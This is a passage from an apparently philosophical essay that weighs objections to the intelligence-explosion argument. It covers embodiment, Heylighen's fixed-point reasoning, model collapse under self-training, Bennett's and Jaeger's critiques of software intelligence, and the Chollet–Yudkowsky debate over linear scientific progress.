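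He then considers the theories that might show this. On the strong version of the embodied theory, all thinking consists partly of bodily processes. The strong enactive theory makes the same claim about movement, and the strong extended theory about outside tools. In each case he finds the evidence much better for some thinking than for all thinking. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who believes that even abstract human concepts have a sensory basis, accepts that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.

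This is a decent argument against the constitution claim, though Chalmers calls it brisk rather than decisive. But a pure thinker is of little use for an intelligence explosion. It has no outputs, so it couldn't pass on a brilliant design or find out whether it worked. What he calls a "pure thinker/talker" is more relevant, because it can also read and write and so could at least send the design to an engineer.

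### Whether having a body is enough

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that most machines with bodies also lack whatever a machine without a body may be missing. They see nothing special about moving through space, because choosing where to step and choosing the next word are both cases of choosing an action. A robot can decide what to look at next, which may help it learn faster. This is only an advantage in efficiency, because a program with enough data could learn the same things.

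For Beaulieu and Kriegman, a system is embodied if it takes part in forming and maintaining its own body, and has something to lose if it fails. An animal's lineage can develop new senses if they help it survive, but a robot with light sensors will never turn them into smoke detectors unless its engineers arranged for this. A phone with a flat battery works again once somebody charges it. They conclude that a program that can't move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

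Their best example is a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. He grew metal threads in a solution by running electricity through it, and gave current only to the parts whose threads responded to sound. The device gradually grew a structure that could detect sound, although Pask hadn't designed any component to do so. But Pask had chosen to reward responses to sound, so the device didn't decide for itself what to detect.

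This definition fits the intelligence explosion surprisingly well, because the machines in that argument redesign machines. A program that could change its own code, sensors and hardware would fit it better than any robot now on sale. Beaulieu and Kriegman would ask who decides what the program may change, because they point out that when engineers let an algorithm modify itself, it usually can't change the list of things it is allowed to modify.

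It is less clear that being embodied in this sense makes anything more intelligent. Bacteria easily meet the standard but have never designed anything. Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that machines embodied in this way would be more flexible. This is plausible, but such flexibility could also make them worse at engineering if they spent most of their effort on staying intact.

Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, call embodiment the key to general AI. They mean roughly the kind of embodiment that Beaulieu and Kriegman dismiss, in which a machine perceives, decides, acts and gets feedback in the physical world. Jiang and colleagues match these four functions to six principles for assessing general AI that Google DeepMind published in 2023. For example, a cleaning robot that learns where dirt collects illustrates learning from experience.

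This shows that robots can contribute to general AI, but not that they are necessary for it. A program that learns which of its code fixes sell best is also learning from experience. To support its title, the survey would need to compare systems that are alike except that one has a body, and it makes no such comparison. Two of the principles it chooses are to judge a system by its capabilities rather than the process behind them and to focus on cognitive tasks, and neither gives any reason to insist on a body.

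### Hard cases

The claims are easier to tell apart when we apply them to systems that have a body only in some respects. The table shows whether each claim allows each system to be intelligent. The efficiency claim doesn't rule out any of the systems.

| System | Constitution | Acquisition | Grounding only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain in a vat with a lifetime of memories | No, unless the vat counts as a body | Yes | Yes, at least for what it already knows |
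| Program with a simulated body | Only if a simulated body counts | Only if a simulated body counts | Yes |
| Remotely operated robot | Yes, if the operator and robot count as one system | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that uses software tools and sees the results | No | Only if it can inherit experience from text | Yes |

The brain in the vat is a problem for the view that intelligence always needs a living body. If surgeons removed an engineer's brain and kept it alive, it is hard to believe that she would immediately stop understanding bridges. Gallagher describes a "weak" form of embodied cognition, defended by Alvin Goldman, on which cognition depends mostly on representations of the body inside the brain. These could apparently persist in a well-equipped vat. Goldman adds that the content of the brain's states would probably change, since it depends partly on what the brain interacts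 with. This seems to be more of a problem for what the engineer learns next than for what she already knows about bridges.

Suppose someone makes an exact copy of her brain, which has all her memories but has never had a body. Chalmers mentions that such cases cause trouble for the view that thinking requires having had senses in the past. Programs, unlike brains, are routinely copied. If one robot spends ten years learning to use its hands, its owners can copy the result into a thousand robots of the same design in an afternoon. So even if the acquisition claim is true, a line of machines might need to learn through a body only once. It would have to repeat at least part of that learning whenever a new design changed the hands.

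A simulated body would make this cheaper still. Ma and Narayanan define a body as something physical but then describe embodiment as "both virtual and physical", so it isn't clear whether they would count a simulated body. Chalmers called virtual embodiment an important path for AI research in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), partly because virtual worlds are much easier to work with than the physical one.

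*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which scientists find a featureless white cube on the Moon and work out that the heat inside it is a sign of computation. One process in the cube simulates a world of objects, and another controls one of those objects as its body. Engineers then add an object of their own to the simulated world, which lets them enter it and meet the inhabitant.

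Shanahan is writing about consciousness, not intelligence. He thinks we can sensibly ask whether something is conscious only if we could in principle meet it in a shared world, which may be a simulated one. On this view, we can't sensibly ask the question about a pure thinker. He also looks for purposeful behaviour, such as handling unfamiliar objects well and recovering when somebody interferes. This is a reasonable test of intelligence too, and a program with a simulated body could pass it.

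Simulated practice also gets faster as computers do, unlike practice with real hands. A machine could try a thousand designs for a hand before anyone built one. However, it would learn how objects behave in the simulation, and if the simulated oil was less slippery than real oil, its skill at assembling simulated gearboxes might not transfer to real ones.

It is hard to say where a remotely operated robot's body ends. Wolfendale distinguishes three things that a human body provides together: something physical to run the mind, a way to act on an environment and be affected by it, and a practical feel for that environment. He sees no reason why they must be in the same place. A surgeon can already operate on a patient on another continent, and Wolfendale thinks a distributed AI could inhabit a body from the cloud. Good's main machines, which held the robots' "brains", would have worked this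 way. Such a machine has hands in every sense that matters for building a successor, and it can change them by connecting to a different robot. Even someone who thinks a body is part of intelligence could accept this kind of machine, provided the body doesn't have to be permanent.

The language model with tools is the closest of the four to existing systems. Shanahan thinks tools make it more reasonable to say that a model has beliefs, because it can check its words against something outside itself. He doesn't think tools give it a body, but he considers a model that can use tools and process images "half-way there", since a robot's movements can become one more kind of tool. Someone who thinks only grounding matters would say the model already has what it needs. But the quality of its grounding still depends on the task. An error message may expose a faulty program within a second, while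 a fault in a gearbox design won't show up until somebody builds the gearbox and tells the model what went wrong.

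## The objection that a system without a body cannot keep improving

A program that never finds out what went wrong with the last gearbox it designed has little reason to design the next one differently. Francis Heylighen, one of the seven wholehearted sceptics in the symposium on Chalmers's paper, generalises this objection in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), where he compares a self-improving program to a brain in a closed vat. The engineer's brain in the earlier example could presumably go on understanding bridges, but Heylighen doubts that such a brain could keep getting *more* intelligent with only itself to work on.

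### From closed systems to fixed points

His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is continual adaptation to the world, through rich contact by way of senses and muscles.
2. A program confined to a computer has no such contact.
3. It also lacks values, so it can't tell which of the changes it could make to itself matter.
4. A closed system that keeps acting on itself settles at a fixed point, which is a state that further action leaves unchanged.
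5. So a confined program that keeps rewriting itself will settle down instead of exploding.

Steps 1 and 2 would be enough if everyone accepted them, because a program without intelligence has none to amplify. But step 1 is close to a definition of intelligence, and Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour alone. Steps 3 and 4 are harder to dismiss, since they apply even to a program everyone agrees is intelligent. Such a program can produce any number of variants of itself. If it has no way to tell which are better, its changes will have no consistent direction, and if it judges them only by its current standards, it may soon run out of changes that count as improvements.

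Heylighen illustrates step 4 with arithmetic. Take the square root of 100, then the square root of the result, and so on:

100, 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15, …

The numbers level off near 1, because 1 is its own square root. Starting higher makes little difference. It takes nine rounds to get from 100 to within 1% of 1, and only eleven from a million.

He also gives an example closer to the case at hand. A compiler translates programs into instructions a processor can run, and an optimising compiler looks for translations that run fast. Since a compiler is itself a program, one can run it on itself. In Heylighen's illustrative figures, this multiplies the compiler's speed by 2 in the first round, 1.3 in the second and 1.1 in the third, or 2.86 in total. If each further percentage gain were a third of the one before it, the compiler would level off at about three times its original speed.

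Real compilers are, if anything, worse at improving themselves than his figures suggest. Once a compiler has translated itself, the new version produces the same translations as the old one, but faster. Running it on itself again normally produces an identical program, and programmers use this to check that the compiler works. The compiler has become faster but no better at making compilers faster, and a self-improving system would need to get better at making improvements.

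Neither example shows that closed systems have to settle, though, because the result depends on the rule. Here are three rules that all start from 100:

| Rounds completed | Take the square root | Multiply by 1.1 | Divide 1 by the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 121 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 133 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.005 | 259 | 100 |

The rules are equally closed, since each takes only its own last result as input. Division goes back and forth forever, and repeated multiplication by 1.1, the kind of rule Chalmers assumes, never settles either. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had objected in the same symposium that a series of ever-smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a minimum size for each increase. The proportionality thesis supports that stipulation, so anyone who thinks the increases would shrink has to dispute the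 thesis. The square root example shows only what would happen if the thesis were false.

Heylighen must be right in one sense. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so if it follows fixed rules and takes in nothing from outside, it will eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the repetition may be too far off to matter.

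Heylighen also concedes that the early gains, before they run out, might still take a program to AI+ or even AI++. This concedes a lot. Suppose that the rule is to take the square root and then multiply it by ten, and that human intelligence counts as 1. The results are

1, 10, 31.6, 56.2, 75.0, 86.6, 93.1, …

They settle at a fixed point of 100, and Chalmers suggested that a hundred times human intelligence might be enough for AI++. Settling rules out unlimited growth, but Chalmers concludes only that there will be AI++, and he thinks physics rules out unlimited growth anyway. Whether a closed system can reach AI++ depends on how high its fixed point is, and we can't infer that from the fact that it is closed.

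### Contact with the world without a body

Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to come only from what he calls the Global Brain, an open, self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. But a system can be open without having a body of its own, so his argument about closed systems may not fully support his first premise.

Language models that train on their own output make a good test case. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, raise what amounts to a modern version of Heylighen's objection. Suppose that a model generates a huge amount of text and that engineers train its successor only to match it. With unlimited text, the training minimises a quantity with two parts:

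H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

Here Q gives the old model's probability of producing each possible text, and R gives the successor's. The successor can't change H(Q), which measures how varied the old model's output is. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor departs from the old model, and is zero only when they are identical. So the best possible successor is an exact copy, and the process reaches its fixed point in one round.

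In practice the copy will be slightly worse, because engineers have to train it on a finite sample. Zenil and colleagues calculate the effect for a toy model that picks its outputs from a short list. They measure diversity as the chance that two outputs picked at random will differ. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the one before, it loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. A model that gives two answers equally often starts with a diversity of 0.5. With 100 samples a generation, its average diversity falls to about 0.18 after 100 generations and to less than 0.01 after 500. Eventually the model settles at random on one answer and gives it every time.

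Heylighen's step 4 is right for loops of this kind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likens the decline to a physical mixing process approaching "a degenerate fixed point". It also reports that when language models revise their own text, the gains usually stop within a few rounds. A review, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes a related failure in which the same model produces and grades the answers. The model makes the same errors in both roles, so it tends to reward confident mistakes.

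The remedy is any check that can show the model to be wrong without relying on the model's own assessment. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish working without human help from working without outside correction. The rules of Go and software tests, described earlier as feedback that needs no human judge, count as outside correction. So does a proof checker, which rejects a faulty proof whatever confidence the program assigned to it. With such checks, none of which involves a body, a system can use no human material and still be corrected from outside.

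A small amount of correction may even be enough. Suppose that each generation learns partly from the world and partly from its predecessor, and let α be the world's share. Every round then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If α shrinks towards zero slowly enough, the error still disappears:

| Rounds completed | Error left if α is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Error left if α is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
| --- | --- | --- |
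| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |

In the right-hand column, half of the original error never goes away, even though every generation learns something from the world. The model is easier than real self-improvement in one respect, because the successor only has to match a fixed target rather than outdo every earlier designer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that real systems degrade in purely closed loops, but that nobody needs to run one and nobody has established how little outside correction is enough.

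Heylighen can still argue that the contact has to be rich, since he writes of "high-bandwidth, sensory-motor interaction with the outside world". But programs have become far better than people at Go by playing themselves, even though the result of a game is one bit of information after a couple of hundred moves. So some kinds of improvement need very little contact. Language models have also exceeded Heylighen's low expectations of systems that learn from text.

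The standards in Go never change, but Zenil and colleagues think the hard case is a system whose tests have to improve along with it. Scientists who investigate an unfamiliar process, for example, have to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which apparent patterns come from the instruments themselves. A program on a server could perhaps make all these decisions, but somebody would still have to build the instruments and use them. Heylighen's argument about closed systems supports the need for contact with the outside world. It supports the need for physical work only where nobody can get the answer without it, and a technician could do that work.

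### What it costs to build in a body

Chalmers answered Heylighen together with two other sceptics, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who feared that AI would lack understanding, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, who feared that it would lack culture. He points out that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. If "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout the argument, it is still plausible that systems with more understanding can create systems with even more. He replies that engineers can build in bodies and culture or simulate them. He finds Heylighen's point about values intriguing, but Heylighen's only reason for it is that values require rich surroundings, so it is no problem for an AI that has them.

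This is a good answer to the charge that the argument is about a brain in a vat, but it has drawbacks that depend on whether the engineers choose robots or simulations.

In a bad case, every generation of robots would need an upbringing as long as a human's, say 20 years. If each generation improved on the last by 10%, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations, or 980 years, which is long even for a claim of "within centuries". Copying what earlier robots had learned would shorten later upbringings, though by less if the bodies changed a lot.

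A simulated upbringing could go much faster. At a thousand times normal speed, 20 years of experience would take about a week, and all 49 rounds would fit into a year. But a program and a simulated world on the same computer form a closed system, just as the program did by itself, so Heylighen could reasonably expect the pair to settle at a fixed point.

Zenil and colleagues would count a simulator that follows known physics as outside correction, because its rules don't depend on what the program believes. Both views seem right as far as they go. A program can learn a great deal by working out what the rules imply, much as a mathematician who factors a large number learns something that the number had already determined. But there is a limit to what it can learn about anything the rules leave out. Zenil and colleagues state it as

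I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

where M is some unknown mechanism in the world, D is the available data, B is background knowledge, Y is whatever the program produces from them, and I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. More computation helps the program find what its evidence already contains, and only a new measurement adds to the evidence. If the simulated oil is wrong, a million years of simulated practice won't correct it.

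Chalmers expected very good simulations of individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allowed another century for whatever else matters in the brain. Adding the extra century for embodiment gives a date of about 2300. However, he was estimating how long brain emulation would take to produce the first human-level AI, not the delay that would recur with every new body.

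His shorter limit of "within years" for the later steps leaves little room for such a delay. Completing 49 rounds in ten years would give each generation less than eleven weeks for design, construction, testing and learning. That may be plenty for a new program, but it is very little time for a new kind of robot that has to find out what its hands can do. His reply therefore defends the claim that superintelligence will arrive within centuries much better than the claim that an explosion will happen within years.

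### Bennett on software and hardware

Heylighen accepts that a program might be intelligent up to a point. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks that the concept of intelligent software is flawed to begin with. A program does nothing until some hardware interprets it, and the same program might play chess on one machine and produce gibberish on another. Bennett writes the outcome as

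f₃(f₂(f₁))

where f₁ is the program, f₂ is the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the world in which the behaviour succeeds or fails. Since success depends on all three, there is no objective answer to how intelligent f₁ is by itself. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind moved the body by way of the pineal gland. Bennett thinks that AI researchers make a similar mistake when they imagine a software mind that acts through a hardware body, and he calls it "computational dualism".

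Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed as an ideal of intelligence. AIXI prefers the simplest explanation of its observations, meaning the one with the shortest program. But a program's length depends on the machine that interprets it, called the reference machine. This makes little difference to pure prediction, where changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. It matters much more when the agent has to act. Bennett cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that AIXI is the most intelligent agent on Legg and Hutter's measure if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine, but loses this guarantee if they don't.

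Bennett's theory treats thinking as happening in a particular part of the environment, such as one computer or one animal. This system has a *vocabulary*, the finite set of facts it can express. A *policy* is a constraint on how the system responds to its inputs. Intelligence, in this theory, is the ability to find, from few examples, a policy that also works in new cases. Bennett argues that the best way to do this is to pick the *weakest* policy that fits the examples, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open.

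Suppose a robot has picked up three red screws by the head. The policy "grip red screws by the head" fits its experience, and so does "grip screws by the head". Leaving out the colour makes the policy weaker, so it covers more cases. A robot that could detect colours but not shapes could not form the weaker policy, however good its program was.

A system therefore reaches the upper bound on intelligence for a task if it has the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct policies and chooses the weakest of them. Bennett shows that the ideal vocabulary would contain every possible fact. No finite system can have such a vocabulary, and a very large one could make tasks intractable. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

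This conclusion is hard to draw from the bound alone. The bound applies to people as much as to machines, and Bennett doesn't say how far below it people are, so there may be plenty of room above them for AI++. He also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, on the grounds that the environment doesn't favor any goal over another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would probably object that this weighting is as arbitrary as any other.

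A program's dependence on hardware doesn't keep it from improving either. Two chess programs can differ enormously in strength on the same laptop, so the laptop doesn't explain the difference. Even if the strength belongs to the program and the laptop together, we can still ask how much a better program would add. The argument does count against an explosion that goes on indefinitely through changes to the code alone, because every fixed machine has a ceiling. But a robot that gives its successor better sensors and hands also gives it a larger vocabulary, so Bennett's theory suggests how an embodied explosion could get past that ceiling.

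### Jaeger on robots and living things

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who draws mainly on biology, argues that no purely algorithmic system can be a true agent, even inside a robot. Better robotic hands would therefore not answer his objection.

Jaeger's model of an agent is the living cell. A cell's metabolism produces proteins, which fold into shape inside the cell. Some of these proteins control what passes through the membrane, which keeps the interior in the condition that folding requires. Each part helps to produce the others, so the cell continually makes itself. In his view, this gives the cell a goal of its own, to stay alive, whereas a program always gets its goals from people, however indirectly.

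A cell also has no clear division between software and hardware, because its genes specify the enzymes that read them. Engineers design computers to keep the two separate, so that the same machine can run many different programs. Even in a robot, a program has to reach the world through sensors and motors that somebody else provided, in a format somebody else chose. Jaeger says that such a program operates in a "small world" where every problem is well defined. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and they first have to work out what is relevant.

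Jaeger lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence. Algorithms can manage reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, but Jaeger thinks they can't use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know.

Much of this could be true without preventing an intelligence explosion. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so a system that only mimicked a brilliant engineer would be enough, provided its designs worked. Jaeger himself accepts that algorithms outdo people at many well-defined tasks. The machines don't need goals of their own either, because people could tell a robot to build a better robot and give it the same instruction. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to take orders, at least if all went well.

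Jaeger's claim about ill-defined problems is a bigger threat to the argument. Nobody can list in advance everything that would make a robot "better", so a designer who can only handle well-defined problems would get stuck trying to improve one. But the evidence for the claim is weaker than it looked in 2023. Jaeger writes that a purely syntactic system has no room for double meanings, yet chatbots can explain a pun. He could call this mimicry too, but then we could no longer use the claim that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity to predict what they will be unable to do.

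Jaeger's example of a bacterium raises a similar difficulty. He says that even the simplest organism can solve the problem of relevance, because bacteria can tell nutrients from toxins. But bacteria inherit this ability because evolution eliminated the ones that got it wrong, and training may shape programs in much the same way.

Jaeger and Bennett can't both be right about computation. They agree that separating software from hardware has misled people, but Bennett removes the separation by describing the whole environment as a computational system. Jaeger thinks that this confuses physical processes with our simulations of them, and that most natural processes don't compute anything. Anyone who wants to use both arguments against the intelligence explosion will have to give up part of one.

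Jaeger writes that an algorithm could overcome this obstacle, but it would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. This would take a kind of computer that nobody knows how to design and materials far more flexible than any now available. Software can already rewire certain chips, but only within limits that the manufacturer has set, and it can't produce the chip. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

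Of the three objections, only Jaeger's would also rule out an intelligence explosion among ordinary robots. Heylighen's argument about fixed points doesn't apply to a robot, because a robot isn't a closed system, and Bennett's ceiling rises as the body improves. Jaeger's objection still applies because a robot runs a program. Building its own successor would take a robot partway towards his exception, since its software would then help to produce the hardware. But the successor's program could still run on another machine, and this separation of program from machine is Jaeger's whole objection. The same separation would greatly help an intelligence explosion, because it lets each machine start with what the last one learned.

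Even Jaeger's exception allows an explosion among machines that grow and maintain themselves as cells do. Another sceptic in the symposium, Selmer Bringsjord, argued that ordinary computers could never create anything more powerful than a computer. Chalmers replied that this holds only if the program is limited to its own resources and to digital inputs and outputs. A program that could observe and manipulate natural processes might direct the assembly of something more powerful than a computer. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that isn't a true agent might run the laboratory that produces one. But the process would probably be slow. Chalmers suspected that enhanced human brains would be at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion, because biological processing is likely to have speed limits. A machine made of living tissue would probably share those limits, and its successor would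 also need time to grow.

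## The objection that surroundings and culture limit intelligence

Giving a machine a body, or even growing one in a laboratory, wouldn't fully answer François Chollet. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that a mind also depends on the problems it meets, the people who bring it up and the tools its civilisation has collected. A robot with superb hands could still lack all of these. His case consists of roughly five claims:

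1. Intelligence is always specific to a situation, so no system is intelligent in general.
2. A clever person's surroundings, not their brain, usually set the limit on what they achieve.
3. Most human intelligence is outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and science.
4. No individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and no individual AI will either.
5. Systems that improve themselves, such as science, make roughly linear progress.

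Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). He tried only to show that Chollet's arguments fail, which is easier than showing that an explosion will happen. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, commented on the essay from a position somewhere between Chollet's and Yudkowsky's.

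### Octopuses and coins

Chollet says that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being a human. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, because it is adapted to hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems.

The theorem is easiest to see with coins. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row say nothing about the next toss, and every way of predicting it is right half of the time. Yudkowsky replies that we don't live in a world like that. In ours, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably do so again, and some methods of prediction work in many more situations than others. He compares a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance with Laplace's rule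 of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a chance of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The table shows the chance each rule gives to heads if the coins land about as often as expected on each side:

| Coin | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule after 10 tosses | Laplace's rule after 100 tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads 73% of the time | 73% | 67% | 73% |
| Heads 7% of the time | 73% | 17% | 8% |
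| Heads and tails alternate | 73% | 50% | 50% |

Laplace's rule is nearly as good as the fixed rule on the first coin and far better on the second. A person would do better than either rule on the third, because she would soon notice the pattern. So one method can be more general than another even though none is best in every conceivable world, and the theorem does not show otherwise.

Yudkowsky's other example is that people can function on the Moon and octopuses can't. This supports Chollet's argument more than Yudkowsky intended, since astronauts survive there only with air, suits and a spacecraft that thousands of other people supplied.

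On the octopus's body, Yudkowsky suggests that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, or write a program that learned to do it. If an AI needed three days to learn to use such a body, he asks, "So what?" He is right that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, but the amount could still be large, and the delay would recur with every new body.

### The patent clerk

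Chollet's second claim rests on the observation that people with extraordinarily high IQs don't take over the world. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He concludes that improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more products. He kept this view in a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. There he says that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

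Einstein is an awkward example for Chollet because he published special relativity while working as a patent clerk. He needed the physics of his day, which supports Chollet, but many other physicists knew the same physics and had better jobs.

Barak agrees that intelligence alone rarely brings influence, and mentions the sad story of William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy. But he thinks that simulated people of even average intelligence would speed up science if there were enough of them and they ran fast enough. This seems right, and it makes what happens to any one clever person much less relevant.

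Yudkowsky objects that humans are too similar for us to learn much from their differences. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Complicated new abilities therefore can't spread unless nearly everyone already has most of the parts. He adds that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and nobody infers from this that humans can't build them.

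The comparison with chimpanzees shows that brains matter. But human brains have changed little in our species' roughly 200,000 years, and people built rockets only in the last few centuries. So either the brain or its surroundings can be the limit, and Chollet goes too far when he writes that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might speed up fiftyfold. By the bottleneck arithmetic Thorstad uses, this requires thinking to take up about 98% of research time now. If it takes up half, progress can't even double. The researchers could ease this limit by shifting to smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expects.

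Chollet has since argued that intelligence also has a limit inside the mind. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. The ratio has a maximum, so improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to the maximum and can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect recall, from external tools.

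This fits badly with the first claim, because a ratio with a maximum gives one way to rank minds regardless of their situation. Towell uses the no free lunch theorem against Chollet, arguing that people may be nearly perfect at the problems their ancestors faced and poor at others. Someone who writes 500 variables in a notebook can still consider only about seven of them together. Towell contrasts this with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes from thousands of interactions at once. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool, and that it learned from structures biologists had spent decades measuring.

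A machine that learned from experience no more efficiently than a good engineer, but did a thousand years of engineering in one year, would be enough to cause the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described.

### What civilisation knows

Chollet writes that feral children never develop human intelligence, and that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". He expects civilisation as a whole to develop superhuman AI over a very long time, and he thinks such an AI could no more create a greater one by itself than any of us could.

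Yudkowsky compares the feral children's minds to human vision, which doesn't develop well in a child who has nothing to see. Light was always present while the visual system evolved, so selection didn't favor a system that could develop without it. Similarly, children's need for adults doesn't show how much of their intelligence the adults supply. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether a machine could do without such help.

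Yudkowsky uses Go as evidence that a single system could get far beyond what civilisation has achieved. No person could work out the strategy of Go alone and then beat the masters. AlphaGo, the program that first beat them, started from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from only the rules and surpassed all human players after three days of playing itself. This refutes any general claim that a single system can't get far beyond civilisation. However, AlphaGo Zero did so only at playing Go, and designing the program still took a team of researchers with a great many computers. Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be an exception. One possible reason is that there is no test of which AI design is better as simple as the rules that decide who wins at Go.

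The fourth claim has a more basic flaw. No individual has built an airliner either, but large companies build them. If a machine were only as capable as one good engineer, its owners could still make enough copies to staff a company. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, treats copying as one of the main mechanisms of an explosion.

Chollet would say that larger groups find it harder to coordinate. Yudkowsky accepts this for people, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players working together online. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech. But the example also counts against the idea that copying a machine would add much capability, unless machines combine their efforts much better than the chess players did. A thousand copies of one engineer may also all overlook the same mistake.

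If the third claim is right and most intelligence is in books and computers, a machine that can read and use them starts with most of it. However, Willison (2025) quotes a remark by Chollet that understanding is "always self-built", so that a learner has to reinvent an idea to grasp it. Every generation of people therefore spends decades at school. A program might have to do the same work, but only once, since its copies would start with the result.

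### Linear progress

Chollet points out that self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, and investors can reinvest what they earn. None of these systems has exploded, because when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His main example is science, which is also where Barak disagrees with him most. Barak thinks science has accelerated because it makes its own tools. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, which now simulate physics.

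Yudkowsky says that the world economy's exponential growth refutes Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly. But linear progress could still produce exponential growth. Suppose scientists make one important discovery a year and each raises output by 2%. After a century the economy is about seven times as large, although discoveries still arrive at one a year. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has been roughly linear, but he blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single machine.

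In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet makes the claim more precise by saying that science uses exponentially more people, money and computers but its output is linear. He cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the importance of discoveries from the past century or so, and the total importance per year was flat in every discipline. (Older discoveries may have an advantage, because later scientists have had longer to build on them.) He compares this to a device that speeds up in proportion to its own acceleration until air resistance stops it. He says this is an intuition and that he isn't trying to prove anything.

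However, people have always supplied the extra resources. In an intelligence explosion, progress itself would supply them. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the first step forward takes a year, and that every step takes twice as much work as the one before. The result depends on how much each step adds to the amount of research that the AI can do:

| Research capacity after each step | Time for the tenth step | Time for all ten |
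| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times as much | 13 years | 50 years |
| Twice as much | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 9½ days | 2.9 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows, which illustrate a simple case of the threshold in Ord's model. Chollet is right that improvement can feed on itself without exploding, as in the first row, but we can't tell from the history of human science which row AI is in. Naam's September 2026 post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, tries to measure the loop directly and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam admits that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

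Chollet also explains the linear trend in a way that weakens his case. He says science works like a market. If people invest less, easy discoveries accumulate until somebody picks them up, and investment adjusts to produce the steady progress the community expects. But then the trend depends partly on what people expect and will fund, and a machine that made research much cheaper could change both.

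His work since then is consistent with the essay. The Decoder reports that his research lab, Ndea, aims to build an AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up science. He never denied that a machine could do this, only that its self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Waiting for experiments

Even a machine that has read everything will sometimes need to know something that nobody has measured. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay for the belief that enough intelligence could solve problems by thought alone. To find out how cells age, somebody has to study ageing cells, and the scientist's intelligence doesn't make the cells age faster.

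Loosemore and Goertzel accept that an AI would need experiments, and that some can't be split into parts that run at the same time. But they think the time an experiment takes often depends on how clever the experimenter is. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, a clever enough machine might get the same information from much smaller and faster tests.

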